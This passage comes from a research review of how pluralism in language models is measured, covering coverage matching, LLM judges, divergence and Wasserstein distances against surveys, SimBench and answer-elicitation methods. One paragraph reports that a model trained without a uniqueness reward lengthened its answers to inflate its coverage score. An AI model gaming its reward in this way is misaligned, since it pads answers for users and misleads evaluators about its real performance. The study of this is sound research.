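3. It accepts the pair if their similarity is at least 0.70, and removes both from further matching.
4. It repeats the process until no such pair remains.

Coverage is the share of reference entries that are matched to a sentence in the answer. Each entry and each sentence can be matched only once, so an answer gets no extra credit for rewording a view. This rule can be too strict, because a sentence that combines two views gets credit for only one.

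To test the matching, they paraphrased known perspectives and checked whether the software could trace each one back to its source. It found every correct match in 94.4% of cases. The best of four small language models prompted to do the same job did so in 81.6%, and a basic embedding model without the one-to-one rule in 72.8%. But they chose the similarity threshold that did best on this test, so the 94.4% is probably a little high. Deliberate paraphrases are also easier to match than the sentences a model writes on its own.

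During training, the model received a reward for coverage and a smaller one for uniqueness, the share of its statements that were distinct. When the researchers removed the uniqueness reward, answers kept growing longer, which they describe as an attempt to inflate coverage. On situations with five perspectives, uniqueness was 97.7% with the reward and 91.4% without it, while the entailment score was almost the same (54.6 with, 53.9 without). A high uniqueness score does not show that the views are valid, since ten different views that nobody holds would all count as unique, and this training scheme had no penalty for them.

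### One answer or many

PluralEval and the entailment scores measure what a single answer contains, while other methods pool many answers from the same model and measure what they contain together. A model can get a high pooled score without giving any one user the full range, as with the model in the car-free example that answered like a random resident.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compares pools of human book reviews from Goodreads with pools of reviews by models, at two levels. At the lower level, which works with sentences, software grouped the sentences of 1,000 human reviews of each book into clusters of similar meaning, called aspects. It then assigned each sentence of the models' reviews to one of these aspects. Coverage is the share of aspects that contain at least one sentence from the model.

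At the higher level, the researchers cluster whole reviews by how many of their sentences fall under each aspect. Each cluster is a perspective, meaning a typical combination of aspects. A model can cover every aspect and still miss perspectives. Across a hundred reviews, it might mention the slow pace, the beautiful prose and the weak ending, but never write a review in which the prose makes up for the pace.

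Majer and colleagues tested five models with an ordinary prompt, with a higher temperature (which makes word choice more random) and with personas, where the model writes each review as a different invented character. Some combinations of model and prompt covered nearly the full range of human reviews, but rarer aspects were still underrepresented. The researchers measure this difference in proportions with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each aspect occurs in the human and model reviews.

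The coverage score has no matching measure of validity. The method drops sentences that fit no cluster, so it doesn't penalize a model for points that no human reviewer made. An aspect is also broader than an opinion. Embeddings often place "I loved the ending" close to "I hated the ending", and if both land in the same cluster, a model can cover that cluster by only praising endings.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* reports both measures for pooled answers, comparing each model response with individual human responses rather than with clusters. Yang, Wenger and So convert all the responses into embeddings and set a radius based on the typical distance between human responses. A human response is covered if at least one model response falls within that radius of it. The In-Boundary Rate, which corresponds to validity, is the share of model responses that fall within the radius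 of at least one human response.

Yang, Wenger and So illustrate this with four human ideas for using a rope: "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Coverage is 3/4, because the first suggestion matches both lasso ideas, and the In-Boundary Rate is 2/3. Deduplication would merge the two lasso ideas and lower coverage to 2/3. They keep such near-duplicates deliberately, to measure different ways of expressing similar content. For Overton pluralism, where the unit is a view, keeping near-duplicates gives common ideas extra weight.

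One study tested five open models on three tasks: finding uses for everyday objects, naming words that are as unrelated as possible, and writing Harry Potter stories. It scored a second group of human responses the same way as a baseline.

| Measure | Source of responses | Uses for objects | Unrelated words | Harry Potter stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models, temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
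| Coverage | Models, temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Coverage | Second human group | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| In-Boundary Rate | Models, temperature 0.3 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.973 |
| In-Boundary Rate | Models, temperature 1.0 | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| In-Boundary Rate | Second human group | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.899 |

The higher temperature raised coverage a good deal and lowered the In-Boundary Rate slightly. The models still covered far less than the second human group, and the gap was widest for unusual responses.

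In the last row, about one human response in ten fell outside the boundary set by other people's responses, so a perfect validity score is not the right target. A model that scores higher than people may be sticking to common ideas. The human row for coverage is just as useful, because even people drawn from the same source score only about 0.89.

These figures depend on the radius, as entailment scores depend on the entailment model. On the object task, the models' average coverage was 21% of the human group's at a smaller radius, 40% at the standard radius and 60% at a larger one. The models covered less than the human group at every radius tested, so that finding is more reliable than any single percentage.

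In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) measured the range of political positions a model is willing to argue. They had 27 models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. Each model wrote the essays once without a role and again in each of eight extreme roles, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with the statement, and the ratings gave the model a position on the compass for each role. The score is the area that these positions span, as a percentage of the whole compass.

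The scores ranged from 0.3% for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. To check the ratings, the researchers judged 248 essays themselves and agreed with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 90.3% of them when they reduced the scale to two categories.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi call this area the model's Overton window, but it differs from Overton pluralism as the rest of the field uses the term. The score has no human reference, so it can't show whether the model covers views that people hold. It is also a poor guide to what users get if they don't request a role. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the widest range, yet its default essays were clearly left-wing and liberal. The test is closer to steerable pluralism, because it measures whether a model will take up a position on request. A small area may mean that the model refused, couldn't argue the position, or ignored the role.

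### Predicting people's ratings

A model judge can also stand in for the participants. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant in OvertonBench would rate an answer, then calculated coverage from the predictions as if they were real ratings. For each prediction, the judge received the participant's written opinion and their ratings of other models' answers to the same question. The researchers tested this on the 15 political questions.

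On single ratings, the judge's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale and had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the real ratings. Simply averaging the participant's other seven ratings did almost as well, with a mean error of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.64. Much of the judge's accuracy may therefore come from estimating how generously each participant rates answers in general.

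This knowledge does not help to compare models. The simple method predicts nearly the same rating for all eight answers that a participant read. If anything, it ranks the models in the wrong order, because the average for a well-liked answer leaves out that answer's own high rating. A method can therefore predict single ratings well without being able to tell which model covers more views.

For the ranking of models, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores. The published scores for each model seem to tell a different story:

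| Model | Human score | Predicted score | Human rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 0.226 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.292 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 | 8 | 7 |

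The ranks and the correlations that follow are original calculations from these rounded scores, not results from the paper. The rank correlation between two orderings of n models is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 62, so ρ = 1 − 372/504, or about 0.26.

Both figures can be right because they describe different tests. The researchers got 0.88 by replacing one model's human ratings with predictions, keeping the human ratings for the other seven, and comparing the new ranking with the original. They did this for each model in turn and averaged the results. The seven models with human ratings always stay in the right order relative to one another, so only one model can be out of place each time. Repeating the procedure with the rounded scores gives an average of about 0.89, close to the published figure.

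If the judge put the replaced model at a random rank, the average correlation would still be about 0.84. The reported 0.88 is only slightly better than that, and it doesn't show that the judge could rank eight models by itself.

The figure of 0.26 is also uncertain because it comes from only eight models. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlation among the other seven is about 0.68. The human ranking is imprecise too, since only o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 differed significantly from the average on these questions. Even a perfect judge might not reproduce the order of models that are nearly tied. But the size of the errors is also a concern, because the predicted scores miss the human ones by about 0.05 on average, while the gap between the best and worst human scores is only 0.14.

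Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to narrow down candidates before a human study, not to replace the study. They report that the judge's top four models include three of the human top four, and its top six include five of the human top six. Choosing at random from the eight models would get an average of two of the top four right and 4.5 of the top six. The judge also ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, although people ranked it seventh.

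The same caution applies to the newer models that only the judge has scored. It gave Grok 4 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, and the paper lists them alongside the eight older models. The judge's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.10 too high. An error of that size could move Grok 4 from second place to the lower half of the list.

### Changing the judge's instructions

Fu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions when they tested their trained models on OvertonBench's questions. The original prompt has the judge estimate whether a participant would feel that the whole answer represents their view. They object that this often favours an answer that takes one side over one that presents several. In the human ratings described earlier, a one-sided answer on carbon emissions satisfied far more people than a balanced one, which is consistent with their objection.

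Under the new instructions, the judge looks for at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's opinion, and it should not mark an answer down just for including other perspectives. A rating of 4, the threshold for coverage, requires the matching perspective to be "present and sufficiently prominent". Fu and colleagues call this an adjusted setting and acknowledge that it measures inclusion, whereas the original measures whether one person feels represented.

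With the new prompt, their trained Qwen3 8B scored 0.428, against 0.337 for the same model instructed to discuss several perspectives. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.441. The results table gives scores only for the new prompt, so it doesn't show how much the new wording raised them. The new wording probably helps answers that list many views, which the training rewards. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to score the same answers with both prompts.

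The new scores aren't comparable with the human ones, because Fu and colleagues also used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their prompt contains the participant's written opinion but none of their ratings. The trained Llama 3.2 3B got 0.424, higher than DeepSeek V3's 0.417, the best human-rated score on all 60 questions, but this doesn't show that a very small model covers more views than any of the eight that people rated.

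Overton pluralism is defined by which views an answer contains, not whether readers like it, which is a good reason to measure inclusion. But OvertonBench's human ratings can't be used to confirm that the new judge is accurate, because participants rated how well the whole answer represented them. Asking people directly about inclusion may not solve this either, since participants in Stray and colleagues' study hardly distinguished inclusion from approval.

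## Distances between a model's answers and a survey

Distributional pluralism, unlike coverage, depends on how common each view is. To test it, researchers put a survey question to a model, calculate the share of its answers that goes to each option, and measure the distance between those shares and the survey's. A distance of zero means the shares are identical. Widely used distance measures penalise different errors, so they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

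In the formulas below, P(y) is the share of people who chose option y, and Q(y) is the share of the model's answers that are y. Researchers obtain Q in several ways that give different results, but the distance formulas are the same for all of them.

### The formulas

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over the options y.

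Total variation distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for their distribution to match the survey's. A value of 0.2 means that 20 of every 100 answers would have to move to a different option. The distance ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 1 only when the model never gives an answer that anyone in the survey gave.

Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the shares as ratios:

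KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)).

The divergence KL(P‖Q) measures how much more surprising the survey answers are, on average, to someone who expects the model's percentages than to someone who knows the true ones. Its unit is the bit when the logarithms are to base 2. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if even one respondent chose an option y that the model never gives, because Q(y) is then zero and the ratio P(y)/Q(y) is infinite. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number, KL(Q‖P), which is infinite when the model gives an answer that nobody in the survey chose.

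Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M).

M, the average of P and Q, is above zero wherever either of them is, so the ratio never involves dividing by zero. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the resulting Jensen-Shannon divergence. It lies between 0 and 1 in bits, or between 0 and about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance.

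Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence, so a divergence of 0.04 and a distance of 0.2 describe the same gap. The two measures are easy to confuse. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses the abbreviation JSD for the distance. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the divergence, but calls the results distances in its plots. Percentage changes also depend on which measure a paper reports. One model in *Mind the Gap* improved from 0.47 to 0.32 when asked about religion in Sri Lanka in Sinhala instead of English. If a single question's divergence fell by that much, the reduction would be 32%, while the matching distance would fall from 0.69 to 0.57, or about 17%. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which measure they used and the base of the logarithm.

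The 1-Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, takes account of how far apart the options are. Picture the model's answers as piles of earth along the scale. The distance is the least work that would rearrange them into the survey's piles, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. For n ordered options that are one step apart,

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to n − 1,

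where F_P(k) is the share of people who chose option k or an earlier one, and F_Q(k) is the same for the model. The largest possible value is n − 1, when everybody chose one end of the scale and the model always chooses the other. Santurkar and colleagues turned this into an alignment score that runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match:

Alignment = 1 − W(P, Q) / (n − 1).

The score is the distance between the model's answers and the survey, averaged over all questions. Only the Wasserstein distance needs ordered answer options. The other measures stay the same when the options are shuffled, so they work for any multiple-choice question but ignore any order the options have.

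### One survey question, two rankings

Suppose a survey asks whether people support a new law, and two models answer the same question:

| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Compared with the survey, model A shifts 20% of the answers from "strongly support" to "support". Model B shifts only 10%, but from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose".

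The total variation distance is ½ · (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 for A and ½ · (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1 for B. The Jensen-Shannon divergence for A uses the average of A and the survey, which is (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1). The survey is 0.042 bits from this average and A is 0.044 bits from it, so the divergence is their mean, about 0.043 bits. The same steps give about 0.017 bits for B.

The Wasserstein distance adds up the differences between running totals. The survey's running totals after the first three options are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Model A's are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, which differ from the survey's only at the first option, so its distance is 0.2. Model B's are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, which differ by 0.1 at all three options, so its distance is 0.3.

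| Measure | Model A | Model B | Closer to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.200 | 0.100 | B |
| KL(P‖Q), in bits | 0.179 | 0.066 | B |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, in bits | 0.043 | 0.017 | B |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.207 | 0.132 | B |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.200 | 0.300 | A |
| Alignment score | 0.933 | 0.900 | A |

The measures that rank B higher treat the four options as unordered categories. They count mistaking a strong supporter for a strong opponent as no worse than mistaking them for a mild supporter, so B scores better because it makes half as many errors. This would be appropriate if the question asked which of four cities people wanted to live in.

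The Wasserstein distance adds up errors by the step, so moving one answer three steps is as bad as moving three answers one step. Model A scores better on it because A's errors are small. On a question about a law, this seems closer to what most readers care about. Model A gets overall support right, at 70%, while B puts it at 60% and doubles the share of strong opponents. But B is better for a reader who wants to know how many people are strongly in favour, since the true share is 40% and B gives 30% while A gives 20%.

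### A view the model never gives

A model's answers can be a small distance from a survey's even if the model never expresses a view that some respondents hold. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people in a subgroup choose three answers in the shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the model predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0.0). The total variation distance is only 0.1. If the options are ordered, the Wasserstein distance is also 0.1 and the alignment score is 0.95. Yet the model never gives the third answer, which one in ten people in the subgroup chose.

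Another model might answer (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Its total variation and Wasserstein distances from the survey are the same as the first model's, but it gives every view some probability. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does differ, at about 0.057 bits for the model with the missing view and 0.010 for the other. Even so, someone who saw only a score of 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1 would hardly suspect that a view was missing.

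KL(P‖Q) reacts most strongly, since it is infinite for the model with the missing view. A single infinite value makes an average over hundreds of questions infinite too, and so useless. Evaluators can replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they pick. For example, the divergence is about 0.22 bits if the model's answer becomes (0.7, 0.29, 0.01), but about 0.88 bits if the last share is 0.0001 instead.

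Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting a separate check for missing answers alongside the overall distance. A simple version would list every option that at least 5% of people chose but the model gives less than 1% of the time. Any thresholds would be arbitrary, but these are easy to understand. The check can't replace the distance, because a model that splits its answers evenly among the options leaves none out but may still get every frequency wrong.

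Correlation is a poor substitute too. Suppose a model answers the question about the law with (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22). Its shares rise and fall exactly in line with the survey's, so the correlation is 1. But it puts strong opposition at 22% when the survey's figure is 10%, and its total variation distance is 0.16.

### How researchers choose

Elle tests seven reward models on two datasets, choosing the distance based on whether the answer options are ordered. The study uses the Wasserstein distance for 493 OpinionQA questions with ordered options and the Jensen-Shannon distance for PRISM, where the options have no order. It then converts each distance to an alignment score by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1.

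Earlier studies were less consistent in their choice of measure. Elle's overview of them includes correlation, Euclidean distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence, Jensen-Shannon distance and Wasserstein distance. Durmus and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon distance for GlobalOpinionQA, although it ignores the order of the answers and one of the benchmark's sources, the World Values Survey, contains ten-point scales. Results on GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA are hard to compare, even for the same model, because the two benchmarks use different measures.

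Some questions can be scored with or without an order among the answers. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, predict how people vote in six national elections. The parties on a ballot have no natural order, but a researcher could order them from left to right and treat a switch between neighbouring parties as a small error. The researcher would then have to decide where each party belongs, which total variation and Jensen-Shannon do not require.

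Matching the distance to the question is sensible, but it makes a single overall score harder to interpret. In the example of the law, model A has an alignment of 0.93 based on the Wasserstein distance and 0.79 based on the Jensen-Shannon distance. If a benchmark combines the two kinds of score in a simple or weighted average, a model's result depends partly on how many questions have ordered options. It is safer to report the two groups of questions separately.

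Reporting several distances for the same answers can also reveal mistakes. When options are one step apart, the Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the total variation distance, because every misplaced answer has to move at least one step. The Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits is never larger than the total variation distance. So on a short scale, the same answers can't have both a very high alignment score and a very high divergence.

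Shankar and colleagues compared models with Pew surveys from 12 countries and territories in Asia. They report Jensen-Shannon divergence, the alignment score and the Hellinger distance, which is the square root of ½ · Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))² and also ignores the order of the answers. For Llama 3.2 in Taiwan, one row of their results lists an alignment of 0.95 and a divergence of 0.88. On a five-point scale, an alignment of 0.95 means an average Wasserstein distance of 0.2, so the divergence on the same questions could be at most 0.2. The two figures probably cover different questions, since the paper's text gives the high alignment scores for questions unrelated to religion and the divergences for questions about religion. A reader who assumed that both figures covered the same questions might conclude that Llama represents Taiwanese opinion almost perfectly, even though its divergence on religion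 was close to the maximum possible.

### Equal steps and "don't know"

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) makes the usual case for the Wasserstein distance, that mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" should count as a smaller error than mistaking it for "strongly disagree". This is a good argument for taking the order of the answers into account, but it doesn't show that the steps between them are equal, which the standard formula also assumes.

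If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the gaps between four options, the distance becomes

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)| · dₖ.

In the earlier example, model A's distance is 0.2 · d₁ and model B's is 0.1 · (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), so A is closer only if d₁ is less than d₂ + d₃. That is plausible for a scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". But suppose the same shares came from a question about how often people cheat on their taxes, with the options "never", "rarely", "sometimes" and "often". Never and rarely arguably differ in kind, so a researcher might set d₁, d₂ and d₃ to 3, 1 and 1. Model A's distance is then 0.6 and B's is 0.5, so the ranking flips again. A cautious researcher would try a few reasonable spacings and report whether the conclusions change.

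Numbered scales may not avoid the problem, because people don't necessarily use the numbers evenly. Czolgowski and Iyasele use a World Values Survey question on which people rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. In the United States, 39% of respondents chose 10. Some of them may be much more religious than those who chose 9, since 10 is the highest option.

"Don't know" is not a point on the answer scale. Czolgowski and Iyasele removed these responses, along with refusals and missing answers, before they calculated any distances. This common practice keeps the formula simple, but it changes the human distribution that the model is compared with. Suppose that 20% of the people in the survey about the law said they didn't know, that the other 80% divided as before, and that a model never says "don't know" and answers (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The model matches the survey perfectly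 if the researcher drops the uncertain respondents, but the total variation distance is 0.2 if "don't know" counts as a fifth option, because a fifth of the people gave an answer that the model never gives.

The researcher could also put "don't know" in the middle of the scale, halfway between "support" and "oppose". The Wasserstein distance for the same model is then 0.2 and its alignment score is 0.93. But this treats people with no opinion as if they had a moderate one. For a claim about pluralism, it seems better to compare the rate of "don't know" separately and apply the Wasserstein distance only to people who took a position. A model that sounds certain where many people are unsure misrepresents them, and a distance that excludes those people can't measure this.

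### What to compare a distance with

A raw distance means little by itself. Suppose a model's answers have a total variation distance of 0.1 from the survey on each of two yes-or-no questions. On the first, 95% of people said yes. A 50/50 split would be 0.45 away from the survey, so the model has done well. On the second, 55% said yes. A 50/50 split would be only 0.05 away, so the model has done worse than a guess that uses no information about people.

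Alignment scores have the same problem and tend to look high. In the law example, an even split over the four options has an alignment of 0.83, compared with 0.93 for model A and 0.90 for model B. Even the worst possible answer, "strongly oppose" every time, gets 0.33. The score can reach zero only if everybody in the survey chose the same end of the scale. If half the respondents strongly agree and half strongly disagree on a five-point scale, a model that always picks the middle gets 0.5, even though no respondent gave that answer.

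*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models with 66 countries and regions on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, at 0.86. DeepSeek R1's alignment ranged from 0.79 for Egypt to 0.90 for the United States. Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether these scores are good or poor.

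Liu and colleagues provide one baseline, the average answer of people across all the countries. Chile's alignment with DeepSeek R1 was 0.89, almost as high as that of the United States. But the worldwide average was even closer to Chilean opinion, so a researcher estimating Chilean views would have done better to use the average than the model. For the United States, the model and the average were about equally close. Comparing a model with the worldwide average is a harder test than comparing it with an even split, and a better test of whether the model captures something specific to a particular country.

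Comparing a distance with a baseline can also expose failures that are unclear from the distance alone. Czolgowski and Iyasele divide their distances by the largest possible value, so that 1 is the worst. Their highest figure for any model and country is 0.436, for the Chinese model Qwen3-4B on Chinese respondents. The Chinese mean on the question about God was 2.8, and 52% of people chose 1. An even split over the ten points has a mean of 5.5, which is 2.7 points higher, or 0.30 after division by 9. Given how many people chose 1, the even split's distance from the Chinese answers can't be much larger than 0.30. If the demographic groups in the study resemble the country as a whole, Qwen did clearly worse than an even split.

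Answers spread almost evenly across the options can also score well. Elle converts a reward model's scores into shares by taking the exponential of each option's score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, so a model whose scores barely differ gets a nearly even split. On PRISM, alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. Some of that range may reflect how sharply each model separates the options rather than what it has learned about opinions. Comparing each result with the alignment of an even split would help distinguish the two.

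### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) include the even split in the score for *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys and personality tests to moral dilemmas and economic choices. One part has 7,167 questions about each dataset's participants as a whole. The other has 6,343 cases, each about a specific group, such as people aged 30 to 49, in one of five large surveys.

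If U is the even split, the basic score is

S(P, Q) = 100 · (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)).

A perfect match scores 100, an even split scores 0, and anything further from the survey than an even split scores below 0. In the example of the law, the even split has a total variation distance of 0.2 from the survey. Model A is also 0.2 away, so it scores 0, while model B scores 50. A baseline makes a distance easier to interpret, but the models' ranking still depends on which distance is used. With the Wasserstein distance, the even split is 0.5 from the survey, and the same formula would give A 60 and B 40.

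The basic formula is undefined when people divide evenly, because it divides by TV(P, U), which is then zero. Hu and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the average of TV(P, U) over the dataset. The average score over the dataset still measures improvement over an even split, but the score for a single question no longer does. For example, suppose the dataset's average TV(P, U) is 0.35 and people are only 0.02 from an even split on one question. An even split would score 94 on that question, and a model twice as far from people's answers would score 89.

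| Model | SimBench score | Total variation distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 0.191 | 0.057 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 0.209 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 34.52 | 0.211 | 0.069 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32.89 | 0.216 | 0.069 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 28.99 | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.40 | 0.231 | 0.085 |
| Even split | 0 | 0.348 | not reported |

Most of the 45 models, all from 2024 or 2025, scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is still in first place in a version of the paper that cites work from 2026, so the benchmark provides little information about current models.

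Hu and colleagues interpret the top score of 40.80 to mean that the model closes about 40% of the gap between an even split and the human answers, which follows from the formula. They also say that the model's predictions are closer to an even split than to the human answers. This does not follow, because the score does not measure the distance between the predictions and an even split. In the example above, Model A scores 0 but is still 0.25 away from an even split. Even a perfect model would score slightly below 100 at best, because survey percentages come from limited samples and it would not match them exactly.

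The order of averaging affects the scores too. Claude's average distance of 0.191 is 45% below the even split's 0.348, but its score is 40.80 because each dataset is scored against its own baseline before averaging. A miss of a given size lowers the score more in datasets where an even split is already close to the human answers. The base version of Gemma 3 4B has an average distance of 0.337, slightly better than the even split's, but its score of −0.65 is worse than the even split's.

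The average also combines very different results. Models did best on ordinary survey questions, with the strongest reaching about 60 on OpinionQA. They did worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas. On tests of manipulativeness, belief in conspiracy theories and taste in jokes, even the best models were often further from people's answers than an even split across the options would be. When the prompt named a specific group, the five models tested this way scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower than they did for the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are, at 9.9 points, and smallest for groups defined by gender, at 1.2. Groups differ a lot on these questions, so the drop on a typical question is probably smaller.

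Hu and colleagues chose total variation because it has fixed limits, is easy to interpret and stays finite when a model gives an option zero probability. Such zeros are likely because their prompt asks for whole-number percentages. As a check, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which had a correlation of 0.92 with total variation and ranked the top models almost identically. But this agreement is to be expected, since neither measure accounts for the order of the options. Many of SimBench's questions come from surveys with ordered scales, where total variation penalises a miss by one step as much as a miss from one end to the other. Using the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for order, on those questions would test the ranking better.

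The benchmark's most important finding for pluralism is that instruction tuning lowers models' scores on the questions that divide people most. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models, which only continue text, with versions given extra training to follow requests. They sorted the questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people agreed, but the gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. They conclude that tuning pushes a model towards a single best answer at the expense of the variety in human opinion.

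This would fit the theory that training on average preferences suppresses disagreement, but the base models could also do well on divisive questions because their answers are flat. On the most divisive questions, an even split is close to the human answers by definition, and the base models' overall scores were 16 or lower, so they were not far from that baseline. To show that they capture how opinion divides, they would have to beat an even split on those questions specifically. Part of the difference may also come from the method, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages.

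## Reading an answer distribution out of a model

The elicitation method can matter more than the choice of model. In one test, GPT-4's average distance from human answers more than doubled when researchers read its token probabilities instead of asking it to state percentages.

### What each method observes

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every possible token. To measure how a model divides its answers among the options A, B, C and D, researchers can give it the question, record the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of its reply, and rescale them to add up to 1. This takes one pass through the model and involves no sampling error. The result shows how often each letter would come first if the model answered many times, so the method suits uses in which the model replies with a single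 letter. It doesn't work for models whose companies don't give outsiders access to the probabilities.

Researchers can also sample answers and count them. They can have the model write a string of answers in a single reply, such as ABBBAABD, as if it were recording one respondent after another. This suits someone who wants varied answers to try out a questionnaire. They can also ask the question in many separate conversations, which suits a claim about what users receive, since each user also starts a new conversation. The two methods can give very different results. In a string, the model can vary each answer based on the ones it has already written. Nothing carries over between separate conversations, and a model may give the same answer in all of them.

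Researchers can ask the model to state a percentage for each option, such as 25% for A, 20% for B, 45% for C and 10% for D. This estimates how a population answers, which is useful for forecasting a poll, but it doesn't show how the model itself would answer.

### A biased coin and three sets of opinions

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) used a biased coin to show how far the methods diverge. They told GPT-4 the coin's probability of landing heads and had it simulate a flip. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the token "H" should have a probability of 0.6. GPT-4's token probabilities were far from the correct values and too concentrated on one outcome. It came much closer when it wrote 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages. The prompt contained the right answer, so a lack of information can't explain the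 errors in the token probabilities.

However, the 30 flips were not independent draws. The probability of heads changed with the position in the string, whereas a real coin's earlier flips don't affect later ones. A string can therefore have the right proportions without being random. For a coin with a 60% chance of heads, a model that wrote exactly 18 heads in every 30-flip string would get a perfect score, even though a real coin would land heads exactly 18 times only about 15% of the time.

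Meister and colleagues then compared the methods on human opinions. They used 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagree strongly, and a new dataset of 346 people's ratings of how likely they were to read various books. Each prompt named a group, such as Democrats, and some prompts also showed how that group had answered similar questions. The table gives the total variation distance, averaged over datasets, groups and prompts. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

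| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

An even split over the options has a distance of 0.363 from human opinion. All five models get closer than this with both stated percentages and strings, but none of the three models with available token probabilities does so with those probabilities. Among these three, GPT-4 is closest to human opinion when stating percentages, followed by Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Token probabilities reverse this order, so GPT-3.5 appears closest.

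One cause is that the token probabilities are too extreme. Temperature scaling corrects for this by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With τ = 3, for example, a split of 90 to 10 becomes about 68 to 32. Temperature scaling cut GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273, so its token probabilities contain useful information about opinion. But Meister and colleagues chose τ using the human answers, which a researcher without survey data couldn't do.

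For Llama 3, scaling reduced the distance only to 0.469. This is odd, because a high enough τ turns any distribution without zeros into an even split, which would have scored 0.363. The search for τ may have covered too narrow a range.

### The knowledge-to-simulation gap

Meister and colleagues define the knowledge-to-simulation gap as the extra error in a model's string of answers, relative to the error in its stated percentages:

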